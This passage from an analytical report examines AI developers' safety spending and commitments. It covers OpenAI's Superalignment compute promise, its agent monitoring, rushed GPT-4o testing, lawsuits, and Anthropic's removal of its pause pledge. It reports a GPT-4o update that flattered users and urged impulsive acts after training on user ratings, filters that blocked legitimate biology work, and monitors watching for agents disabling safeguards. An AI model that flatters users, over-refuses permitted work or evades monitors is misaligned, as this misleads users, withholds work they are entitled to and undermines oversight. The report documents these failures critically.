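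OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, thanked Leike publicly and agreed that safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model. They put more weight on testing models under development than on theoretical work on making future ones safe. That view is reasonable, but it doesn't explain what happened to the 20%. Altman gave a vaguer explanation for why so many safety researchers had left. The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* quotes him telling the New Yorker in 2026 that his "vibes don't really fit" with much of traditional AI safety.

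### How much a fifth could be

One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20%. The figure might have meant 20% a year for four years, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year at first with most of the compute coming in the fourth year.

The differences are large when a company is growing quickly. As an invented example, suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute in the first year and its total tripled every year. The table compares two readings of the actual promise with a promise of a fifth of all the compute the company would ever have.

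| Year | Total compute | 20 units a year | 5 units a year | A fifth of each year's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 (20%) | 5 (5%) | 20 |
| 2 | 300 | 20 (6.7%) | 5 (1.7%) | 60 |
| 3 | 900 | 20 (2.2%) | 5 (0.6%) | 180 |
| 4 | 2,700 | 20 (0.7%) | 5 (0.2%) | 540 |
| All four years | 4,000 | 80 (2%) | 20 (0.5%) | 800 (20%) |

At 20 units a year, OpenAI would keep its promise in full but use less than 1% of its compute on the problem by the fourth year. Over the whole period, it would use a tenth of what a reader who missed "to date" would expect, or a fortieth at 5 units a year. If total compute doubled each year instead of tripling, the share would fall more slowly, but 20 units would still be only 2.5% of the total by year four.

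Whether OpenAI broke its promise also depends on how the 20% was to be spread over the four years. If it owed 20% every year, Kahn's sources describe a clear breach. If it owed 5% a year, it could in principle have been on schedule when it disbanded the team, since the sources didn't say how much compute the team had received. If most of the compute was due in the fourth year, nobody could prove a breach before July 2027. But OpenAI probably didn't plan to spend most of the compute later, because less than a quarter of the way through the four years it disbanded the team it had called its chief bet.

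### What companies disclose now

Companies publish much more about their safety tests than about what their safety research costs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company is continuing to "invest aggressively" in alignment research but gives no amount.

OpenAI's researchers were still applying to executives for compute in early 2026, and executives refused some of them, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026). Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told critics that long-term, foundational research received most of the company's compute and investment. But foundational research can include work that makes models more capable, so his answer doesn't show how much went to safety. That September, in an MIT Technology Review interview summarised by *Media Monitor* (2026), Chen rejected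 the suggestion that OpenAI was not training safe and aligned models.

Other companies disclose different information about their safety work. Anthropic reassigned more than 100 staff to safety work in 2026, but that figure doesn't show what share of its budget goes to safety. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of research, including *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 145-page plan by Rohin Shah and colleagues from April 2025. That same month, Meta released LlamaFirewall, a free tool that helps developers protect AI agents from attacks, along with a paper about it.

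The Future of Life Institute's index comes closest to a comparison. Its "existential safety" category covers a company's strategy for controlling very advanced AI, its internal monitoring, its technical safety research and its support for research elsewhere. Anthropic and OpenAI both got a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six companies, including xAI, an F. These grades are opinions about the quality of the work, and none of the index's 37 indicators measures a company's safety budget or the share of its compute that goes to safety research.

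### Why people, papers and compute don't add up

Counts of staff or papers can hide a safety team's shortage of computing power. The Superalignment team had about 25 staff, two well-known leaders and published research, but it was running short of chips.

A headcount also changes whenever a company reorganises. OpenAI moved the Superalignment staff to other teams in 2024, and in 2026 it broke up another safety group, as reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. Outsiders can rarely tell whether people carry on with the same work after such a change. A headcount would also stay the same if a company replaced senior staff with an equal number of new graduates. OpenAI's departures in 2026 included its head of ethics and several senior alignment staff, according to Axios reporting cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its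 new AI safety monitoring*.

Companies also differ in what they count as safety work. Alibaba divides it between the team that builds its Qwen models and a company-wide security team. Counting only the Qwen staff would probably understate Alibaba's effort, but counting the whole security team would include people who protect its other businesses.

Paper counts measure finished work but not the resources that went into it, while headcounts do the reverse. Google DeepMind's 145-page plan counts as one paper, and so does a short note about a single experiment. If a company keeps its best security research private to avoid helping attackers, the count leaves that work out.

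A company's total compute can hide large changes in how it is used, even if compute looks like a more objective measure. In August 2026, preliminary tests suggested that OpenAI's unreleased Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and the company moved it into more secure environments. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. Those figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the compute in the workloads OpenAI analysed, and that the total fell by only about 2%. A serious setback for work on Astra would therefore barely show in OpenAI's total use of compute. The spare chips did not necessarily go to safety researchers.

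### Monitoring and the other 20%

OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds 20% to the inference compute, the compute used to run a model rather than train it, of the activity it covers. This figure varies a lot between workloads and is unrelated to the 2023 promise. Small detectors check the model's internal activity for every token, a word or piece of a word, it produces. They pass anything suspicious to larger AI investigators that use more compute. These examine the model's actions and reasoning for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to disable safeguards.

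Designing a better detector is research, but running it all day is a safety cost, like paying a security guard. Reviewing old records is a similar cost, and by September 2026 OpenAI was going through logs of its agents' activity back to January. Running detectors and reviewing logs may turn up something researchers can use, but neither is likely to solve the problem the Superalignment team set out to solve.

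Suppose a company uses 1,000 units of compute and monitors activity that accounts for 250 of them. If monitoring takes 20% as much compute as the activity it covers, it uses another 50 units, or 5% of the original total. If the company then monitors 500 units of activity, monitoring uses 100 units, or 10%. By reporting all of this as safety spending, the company could say it had doubled its effort without running any more experiments. This case is realistic because OpenAI reported in November 2026 that it monitored its frontier models across most internal and external deployment.

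The two 20% figures are easy to confuse. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* explains that OpenAI is not devoting 20% of its chips, budget or researchers to alignment, but the article's headline says AI companies already devote 20% of their resources to the problem.

Monitoring is still a sacrifice for OpenAI. The Next Web notes that the company is covering the cost itself instead of charging customers, just as it prepares to sell shares to the public. Lower safety spending also doesn't necessarily mean less care, because methods can become more efficient. The first version of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, filters that block requests for help with weapons such as nerve agents, added 23.7% to the compute needed to run a model. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that a new version gave strong protection while adding about 1%.

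### The proposal to spend a third

The best-known proposal for a spending target comes from Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in May 2024. They called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. They estimated that only 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety.

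A share of the budget avoids the main weakness of OpenAI's promise because it grows with the company. In the example above, a third of the compute in year four would be 900 units instead of 20. But a third is just a round number, and nobody has a good estimate of what it would take to make advanced AI safe.

The proposal would also work much better as a rule for everyone than as a voluntary promise. If every frontier developer moved a third of its research budget to safety, all of them would slow down, but their relative positions might not change much. A company that did it alone would be competing with two thirds of its budget against rivals using nearly all of theirs.

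Critics can object that companies could meet a target by relabelling existing work. For example, a company might spend 5% of its research budget on alignment research, 10% on monitoring, 10% on security and 9% on stopping its chatbot from giving offensive answers. It could add these up to 34% and declare that it has met the target without funding any new research. Security is especially convenient to count, since a company would protect its trained models from thieves anyway.

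There is good evidence that companies relabel other expenses as research to meet a spending target. China gives a lower tax rate to firms whose research spending passes a set share of their sales. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen et al., 2021) estimates that 24.2% of the research spending firms reported was really other expenses. By that estimate, about three quarters of the reported spending was real, so a target for safety research could do some good even if companies cheated, particularly if an auditor used the same definitions for all of them. The definitions would be harder to write than in the Chinese case, because people disagree in good faith about what safety research is.

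They disagree partly because safety research can also make models more capable. Researchers who were worried about safety did much to develop the method that the Superalignment team expected to stop working, training a model on people's judgements of its answers. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used it on a model with 1.3 billion parameters, and people preferred that model's answers to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI used a similar method to make ChatGPT later that year, and its success intensified the race.

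The Superalignment plan had the same difficulty. An AI system that could do alignment research as well as a person could probably do much other AI research too. By September 2026, OpenAI was describing its goal in *Research acceleration* (2026) as safely building an automated AI researcher, a term that leaves out alignment. A company could put a third of its compute into such a system and count it as safety spending, while speeding up the race that makes safety research urgent.

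This is a reason to be careful about what counts towards the target, but a weak reason to reject safety research in general. A method that makes a model follow instructions better may reduce some risks while helping to sell the model. Companies will tend to fund that kind of work without a target, because it pays for itself. A target would make more difference to research that improves no product, such as training misaligned models to test whether anyone can detect the misalignment.

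## GPT-4o: safety testing under a launch deadline

In the last weeks before a launch, safety testing is usually limited more by time than by computing power or staff. OpenAI drew much criticism for two decisions about GPT-4o, the model it put into ChatGPT in May 2024. It fitted a set of safety tests into one week to keep a launch date, and eleven months later it released an update that had passed the company's tests even though some of its own testers felt that something was off.

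### One week in May 2024

GPT-4o was OpenAI's first major opportunity to apply its Preparedness Framework, its rules for catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) summarises the version then in force, under which testers rated these risks as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or below with safeguards in place, so the tests had to finish before anyone could properly approve the launch.

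In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI's leaders had set the launch date and that testers had then squeezed these evaluations into one week, despite complaints from employees. The article relied on three people who feared retaliation and spoke anonymously. One of them said OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began, and added, "We basically failed at the process." William Saunders, an engineer who had left in February 2024, said publicly that he had seen a pattern of rushing safety work to meet shipping dates, so the problem may have been older than GPT-4o.

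OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, replied that the company "didn't cut corners", though the launch had been stressful for its teams. She said it had tested the model extensively and had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. A member of the team that ran the tests confirmed to the Post that they took a week, which he thought was enough. But he said the timing had been "squeezed" and that afterwards the team had said, "Let's not do it again."

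His team had at least prepared, rehearsing for weeks and keeping human evaluators on standby in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April he had also agreed with the company's leaders, including Mira Murati, that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

This was a sensible plan because it made an alarming result much easier to act on. OpenAI would have lost some improvements to the model but kept its launch day. However, somebody still had to notice the result in time, and the team had warned the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that reviews the risk scores, that the group would have little time to study them. The group could also only advise the company's leaders, who had chosen the launch date and would make the decision.

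A week of testing may well have been enough for GPT-4o. The employees who complained expected the model to pass, and no catastrophe followed. They objected that OpenAI had treated its new safety process as an afterthought, which would matter more with a model that might fail.

Safety testing extended beyond that week. According to OpenAI's system card, more than 100 outside red teamers from 29 countries worked on GPT-4o from early March to late June 2024. They started about ten weeks before the launch, and some were still testing the model about six weeks after it. OpenAI published the card on 8 August, 87 days after the launch. Google's delay with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which drew much criticism the following year, was about a quarter as long.

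### Days instead of months

Held told the Post that OpenAI would allow more time for testing in future. Nine months later, in April 2025, the Financial Times reported that testers had days to assess the company's newer models, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. They had six months for GPT-4, which was released in 2023. One current tester called the change reckless and thought OpenAI should be getting more cautious as its models improved. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) also reported that testing time had fallen from months to days.

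The comparison probably exaggerates the loss somewhat. GPT-4 was a large step up from its predecessor, while many later releases were smaller and more frequent, and a company that has already built automated tests can rerun them quickly. Testers also see only their own part of the work, so a group that gets a model for four days can't tell how long others have had it.

OpenAI had promised more time for testing, but testers said they were getting less. Automation doesn't fully explain this, because some parts of testing remain slow however good the software is.

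### What time buys

A model's first score on a difficult task is often well below what the model can achieve. In a process called elicitation, evaluators look for better prompts and tools that users might find later, or train the model on similar tasks. Elicitation is hard to speed up by adding staff because each attempt depends on what the previous one revealed. If evaluators stop early, the score reflects their lack of practice with the model as much as the model's abilities.

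More time also lets testers repeat each test. If a model can complete a dangerous task in 10% of attempts, a single attempt has only a 10% chance of revealing this ability. Ten attempts have a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and thirty have a 96% chance.

More attempts also give a more precise score. If a model succeeds in 10 of 50 attempts, its measured success rate is 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 11% to 33%. With 160 successes in 800 attempts, the measured rate is the same, but the plausible range shrinks to between 17% and 23%. If a company's danger threshold is a 30% success rate, only the second result would let it rule out that the model has reached it. Developers with enough chips can save time by running short tests in parallel, but extra chips don't shorten tests in which a model works on a task for a day or people try to follow its instructions in a laboratory.

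Developers keep training a model until shortly before release, so testers who start early work on a version the public will never use. OpenAI's outside red teamers had snapshots of GPT-4o from different stages of training. Testing snapshots is a reasonable way to find problems early, but a change made in the last two weeks before release can bring back an old fault or create a new one, so the most important tests need repeating on the final version.

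Finally, the developer needs time to fix the problems found in testing. It may need to retrain the model or build a filter, then check that the fix works and hasn't damaged anything else. If testing ends the day before the launch, the company can do little about any faults it finds.

The following invented schedules show the difference. Both begin when the testers receive what the developer hopes is the final model.

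| Work | One-week test | Eight-week test |
|---|---|---|
| Set up and run the standard tests once | Days 1–3 | Week 1 |
| Improve the prompts and tools, repeat the hardest tests | No time | Weeks 2–3 |
| Specialists and red teams probe the model by hand | Days 4–5 | Week 4 |
| Fix the faults they find | No time | Weeks 5–6 |
| Repeat the tests on the repaired model | No time | Week 7 |
| Review the results and decide | Days 6–7 | Week 8 |

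Suppose a red team needs three days to find a way around the model's refusals. On the one-week schedule it has two days, so it misses the flaw, and the reviewers see no problem in the results. If the team is lucky and finds the flaw on day 5, the company's leaders have two days to choose between postponing the launch, releasing an older version and releasing the model with the flaw. On the eight-week schedule, the team finds the flaw in the middle of week 4, and the developer then has two weeks to fix it and one to test the fix.

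The longer schedule would have delayed the launch by seven weeks. To complete it by 13 May 2024, OpenAI would have needed a finished GPT-4o by 18 March. It could have saved some of that time by rehearsing, as it did, and by testing earlier versions, but it would still have needed the weeks for repairs and retesting.

### The update that flattered its users

The second decision had little to do with a shortage of time. Between May 2024 and April 2025 OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness. It began releasing another on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that its answers were geared towards pleasing users at the expense of honesty or good advice. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI reported in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that about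 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

A week later the company published an unusually frank explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores a model's answers on several qualities, such as correctness, safety and helpfulness. For this update it added a score based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so the new score probably rewarded agreement. OpenAI thought this and other changes had together weakened the effect of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

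Each of the changes had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. This is a good example of why a developer has to test the finished model, but OpenAI did that too, and the results were still good:

- Automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked fine.
- In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like it.
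- OpenAI also had safety tests that could block a release. These dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, though the company checked answers to questions about suicide and health as well.

None of these tests measured sycophancy. The A/B test was arguably misleading on this point, because users who enjoy flattery will rate a flattering model highly. It was also unlikely to detect rare harm. If the update seriously harmed one user in 20,000, it would harm 25,000 of 500 million weekly users, but a trial with 20,000 people would produce only about one case, which nobody would find in average ratings.

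The only warning came from OpenAI's expert testers, staff who talk to each new model in what the company calls "vibe checks". Some of them reported that the updated model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody had explicitly asked them to look for. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores because of a few people's impressions. It released the update, and later called this "the wrong call".

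By Sunday 27 April, complaints and OpenAI's own monitoring had made the problem clear. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, and this quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted roughly five days.

More time would have helped only if OpenAI had used it to build the missing sycophancy test. The test could have been simple, such as showing the model a series of bad plans and counting how often it praised them. Funding safety research does little for users if the people who approve releases don't apply it. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and had researchers working on emotional reliance, but it had not yet made their work part of its release process.

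OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to consider an extra trial phase with volunteers. More importantly, problems with a model's behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, could now block a launch, even if they were hard to measure and the A/B tests looked good. Previously, OpenAI had used its tests for deception and made-up facts mainly to track progress.

This is an improvement because it gives a tester's unease some formal weight. But OpenAI did not explain how many testers must object, how strongly, or who can insist on a delay if the company's leaders disagree. When the update was released in April 2025, the leaders had already heard the warning and had the power to hold it back.

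### What the law asks of a developer

In the two-firm game, testing became the better choice once a firm had to bear more than 30% of the damage from an accident. Lawsuits are one way to make a company bear such damage. People who blame ChatGPT for deaths and other harm have mostly sued under two old branches of American law.

To prove negligence, the person suing has to show that the company owed them reasonable care, that it fell short, and that this caused their injury. Rushed testing is relevant because a jury would compare what the company did with what a sensible developer would have done. There is no settled standard for how long to test a chatbot, so a company's own safety rules and its employees' objections could become important evidence.

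Under strict product liability, the person suing has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but doesn't have to prove that anybody was careless. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes a common argument that ChatGPT was defective because it failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. A manufacturer can also be liable for failing to warn of a danger. Under these rules, liability depends on whether the product is safe, however much the company tested it, so a company could test a model for a year and still lose.

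It isn't certain that either set of rules applies to chatbots. Companies have argued that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as speech. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let a case against the chatbot company Character.AI go ahead and wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that its output is speech, the Daily Journal reported. That was an early ruling in one court, and the company could still raise the argument again. Internet companies also often rely on Section 230, which protects websites from liability for what their users post. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told the Daily Journal that Section 230 doesn't cover OpenAI, because OpenAI itself publishes what ChatGPT writes.

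### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco in August 2025. Their son Adam had died by suicide that April, aged 16, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The *First Amended Complaint*, by the family's lawyers at Edelson PC, makes seven claims, including negligence and strict product liability. The Raines want damages and a court order requiring OpenAI to protect minors and other vulnerable users.

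The Raines allege that Altman knowingly brought the launch of GPT-4o forward and bypassed safety procedures to do it. According to Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, they say Altman wanted to beat Google's release of Gemini and personally overruled safety staff who asked for more time to red-team the model. They also allege that OpenAI had planned the release for late 2024, then moved it to 13 May, one day before Google's event, according to Daily Citizen's *AI Company Rushed Safety Testing, Contributed to Teen’s Death, Parents Allege*.

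The family also alleges that OpenAI weakened a safeguard five days before the launch. They say OpenAI had previously instructed ChatGPT to refuse requests about self-harm, but now instructed it not to encourage self-harm and also not to change the subject or end the conversation. If a jury accepts this, the change may matter more than the length of the testing, since five days left almost no time to find out how the new instructions worked in long conversations. The family argues that OpenAI later tested even GPT-5 almost entirely with single, unconnected prompts, although people in distress may talk to a chatbot for weeks.

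No court has found these allegations to be true, and the public evidence supports them only in part. The Post's report confirms a rushed week of testing, but those tests covered catastrophic risks such as biological weapons, and more time for them might not have revealed anything about conversations with a suicidal teenager. Outside red teamers had started testing in early March. The family's lawyers also expect to show that Ilya Sutskever quit over GPT-4o, according to a press release from the Tech Justice Law Project, a group that brings similar cases. Sutskever's departure became public the day after the launch, but he had been absent since November 2023.

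Adam Raine died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before OpenAI released the flattering update, so the update can't have contributed to his death. But OpenAI's explanation of it may still help his parents' case. The Raines argue that sycophancy was one of the features that made GPT-4o dangerous, and the company admitted that its release process still had no specific test for sycophancy almost a year after the model's launch.

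To win on the testing argument alone, the family would have to prove that a longer test would have found the danger, that OpenAI would then have fixed it, and that the fix would have prevented Adam's death. The strict liability claims don't require proof of the first two points.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In November 2025 it argued that Adam had misused the product and broken its terms, which prohibit asking for advice about suicide or self-harm, as Thubron reported in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*. It also argued that he had suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT, that he had told the chatbot he had sought help from people around him, and that the complaint quoted his conversations selectively. The fuller records are under seal, so outsiders can't judge whether the quotations were selective. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied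 that Adam had used ChatGPT in the very way OpenAI had programmed it to act.

The argument about Adam's history bears directly on causation and could be hard for the family to answer. The argument about the terms of use looks weaker, because manufacturers generally have to allow for misuse they can foresee. OpenAI was already testing its models' answers to questions about suicide, so it evidently expected people to ask such questions.

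### Where the cases stand in December 2026

Seven more suits followed in November 2025, on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. Fortune (2025) reported that the suits accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings. On 3 February 2026, the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) grouped twelve cases, including the Raines', in one court and paused them all until a trial judge took over. OpenAI had supported the grouping and the Raines had opposed it.

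More families have sued since. Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed in June, alleges that OpenAI compressed months of safety testing into a week, and quotes the employee who complained anonymously to the Post about the launch party. Repeating that employee's account in a complaint doesn't make it stronger evidence, though the lawyers may find more in OpenAI's internal records.

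A federal case over a man who killed his mother and himself is also going ahead. OpenAI asked the court to stop it because a similar case was in state court, but Chief Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Defend Federal Suit Over ChatGPT-Linked Deaths* (2026). His ruling was about whether the two cases could run side by side and, like the order grouping the California cases, did not decide whether GPT-4o was defective or whether OpenAI had tested it properly. On 1 December 2026 the families were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*.

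Damages in a single case would have little effect on OpenAI. The Raines' lawyers say the company was valued at $300 billion within a year of launching GPT-4o, so even a $100 million award would be about 0.03% of its value. A long series of awards, or an order to change how OpenAI designs ChatGPT, would matter more.

State governments could add to the pressure. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states did so on 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public its products were safe when they weren't. They accuse it of hurrying from one model to the next without enough testing, and they cite its unfulfilled promise of computing power for safety research as part of the alleged deception. These claims rest largely on consumer protection law, which generally lets a state act against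 misleading statements without proving that a product caused a particular death. Iowa has brought a separate claim over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents, so a court there may have to rule on the testing itself.

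## Anthropic's promise to pause and its removal

A company writes a safety framework to decide what it should do before anyone is harmed, ideally while it has no finished model waiting to go on sale. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar documents within a few months. Anthropic's policy included a promise to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models, but the company removed that promise in February 2026.

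### How a safety framework works

A safety framework consists mainly of if-then rules. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the ideal rule as a pair of measurements, one of danger and one of protection. If the danger reaches a certain level, the protection has to reach a matching level, and if it can't, the company stops. Anthropic's rules on biological weapons show how much work each step takes.

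Anthropic first describes a possible disaster in which people with little training use a model as a tutor to make and release a dangerous pathogen. The company worries most about a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets around a model's protections on almost any request, because it could give many people an unguarded model at once.

Next, the company sets a capability threshold. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model crosses the lower biological threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. A higher threshold covers models that could replace one of the world's leading specialists, of whom there may be only hundreds, on a well-funded team designing a new weapon.

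Then it has to test the model, which is the hardest step. A quiz on laboratory methods is quick, but a model that answers textbook questions correctly can still be little use to a beginner in the laboratory. A better test gives one group of novices the model and another group only ordinary sources, then compares how they do in a real laboratory. In a hypothetical trial, 8 of 30 people succeed with the model and 3 of 30 succeed without it. The difference is 17 percentage points, but with groups this small, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 36 points.

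Anthropic (2026) calls this sort of result a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, whose results were also ambiguous. By the time such trials finish, more powerful models are available.

Tests for the higher threshold use experts. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes the results for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. In one exercise, 16 people worked on bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and 13 of them said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no report from such an exercise has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided the model had not crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz agreed, but complained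 that the company had not made clear what score would have changed its mind.

Each threshold comes with safeguards, which Anthropic has grouped into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 applied to the models of 2023, and the stricter ASL-3 applied to models that may have crossed the lower biological threshold. Under ASL-3, Anthropic uses classifiers to filter requests and answers as they appear, and slower monitoring to look for attacks the classifiers missed. It also pays outsiders who report jailbreaks, and it has to protect the model's weights from theft.

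These filters hinder legitimate work. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2, the widely available version of the same model, blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to another model. Life scientists who want fewer restrictions can apply for access to Mythos through a vetting programme. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than its predecessor. If Anthropic is right that the new filters are just as robust, this suggests that many of the earlier blocks were unnecessary.

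The last step, and the most expensive, is to stop if the model crosses the threshold before the safeguards are ready.

### The promises of 2023 and their first revisions

In the first version of its policy, Anthropic wrote that its safety levels implicitly required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outstripped the company's ability to follow the necessary safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

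Anthropic also promised to write each set of rules before it needed them. It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 straight away and said it would "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". This was a sensible precaution, because a company that already has a dangerous model will be tempted to write rules the model can pass.

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and admitted to some lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, so their scores may have been too low. In one area, the company had not designed its tests to provide the safety margin that the policy required to cover a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

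Version 2.0, published at the same time, loosened some of the rules Anthropic had missed. The maximum interval between full rounds of testing went from three months to six, and a general duty to estimate how further progress would affect the results replaced the sixfold margin. Anthropic argued that the shorter interval had favoured frequent tests over thorough ones, and that nobody could yet calculate the margin reliably. Those are decent reasons, and another change made the policy stricter by requiring the company to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold, instead of running a fixed list of tests. Still, Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders struggle to distinguish a legitimate correction from a weaker commitment unless a company records and justifies each change.

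These revisions kept the central promise. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risks below acceptable levels.

In version 2.1, on 31 March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the next level in advance. It said that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat levels and that the promise would add needless complexity. It promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it moved to stricter safeguards.

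### Claude Opus 4 and the missing definition

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections, on 22 May 2025. The company had not established that the model crossed the biological threshold but could no longer rule this out, so it called the protections "precautionary and provisional". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company's modelling suggested somebody might be able to use the model to try to make something like COVID or a more dangerous flu.

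In this case the if-then rule worked much as Anthropic had intended. Anthropic had doubts about the model, so it added more protection, and the safeguards were ready on launch day. It later said that the policy had led it to develop better classifiers, and that it had managed to introduce ASL-3 alone and at a reasonable cost.

On the day of the launch, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that Anthropic had reached ASL-3 without keeping its promise to define the next level, ASL-4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic later added that its current policy included capability thresholds for ASL-4. But the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests to show when a model was nearing those thresholds, and Anthropic had not published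 these.

Anthropic technically broke no rule in force when it launched Opus 4. But it had withdrawn its promise to pause only about seven weeks earlier, when the model was very probably already in training. It disclosed the change in a marked-up copy of the policy on its website, but its short summary of version 2.1 mentioned only the replacement.

Anthropic had also narrowed its security standard eight days before the launch. ASL-3 no longer required the company to protect the weights against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal them. Anthropic argued that the biological danger came from many people using a jailbreak, and that the few employees capable of stealing a model made little difference to it. This argument is plausible, but it is less convincing because the company was about to apply the standard for the first time.

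### Version 3 and the end of the binding pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. The new version separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations are stricter, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The company also publishes further goals for itself in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, but says they are not "hard commitments".

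Anthropic gave three main reasons for removing the promise. First, its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade anybody else to act. Second, governments had moved slowly, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness. Third, some safeguards needed for later models might be impossible for one company to put in place alone. Anthropic cited the research institute RAND, which judged that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. The company could have defined ASL-4 in a way that was easy to meet, but thought this would undermine the policy's purpose.

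Kaplan also pointed to competition, telling TIME that it made little sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider, reported by Firstpost.

The change made little practical difference for the lower biological threshold. Anthropic still plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections whatever other companies do. It still promises to delay models in some situations, but only "highly capable" models, which it defines as those that cross a separate threshold for automating AI research.

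| Situation when a highly capable model is near | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead |
| Every close rival has strong safety measures | To delay until its own measures are at least as good |
| A close rival has weak safety measures | No promise to delay, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

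Unfortunately, the policy promises least in a close race, which is the most dangerous kind in the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman.

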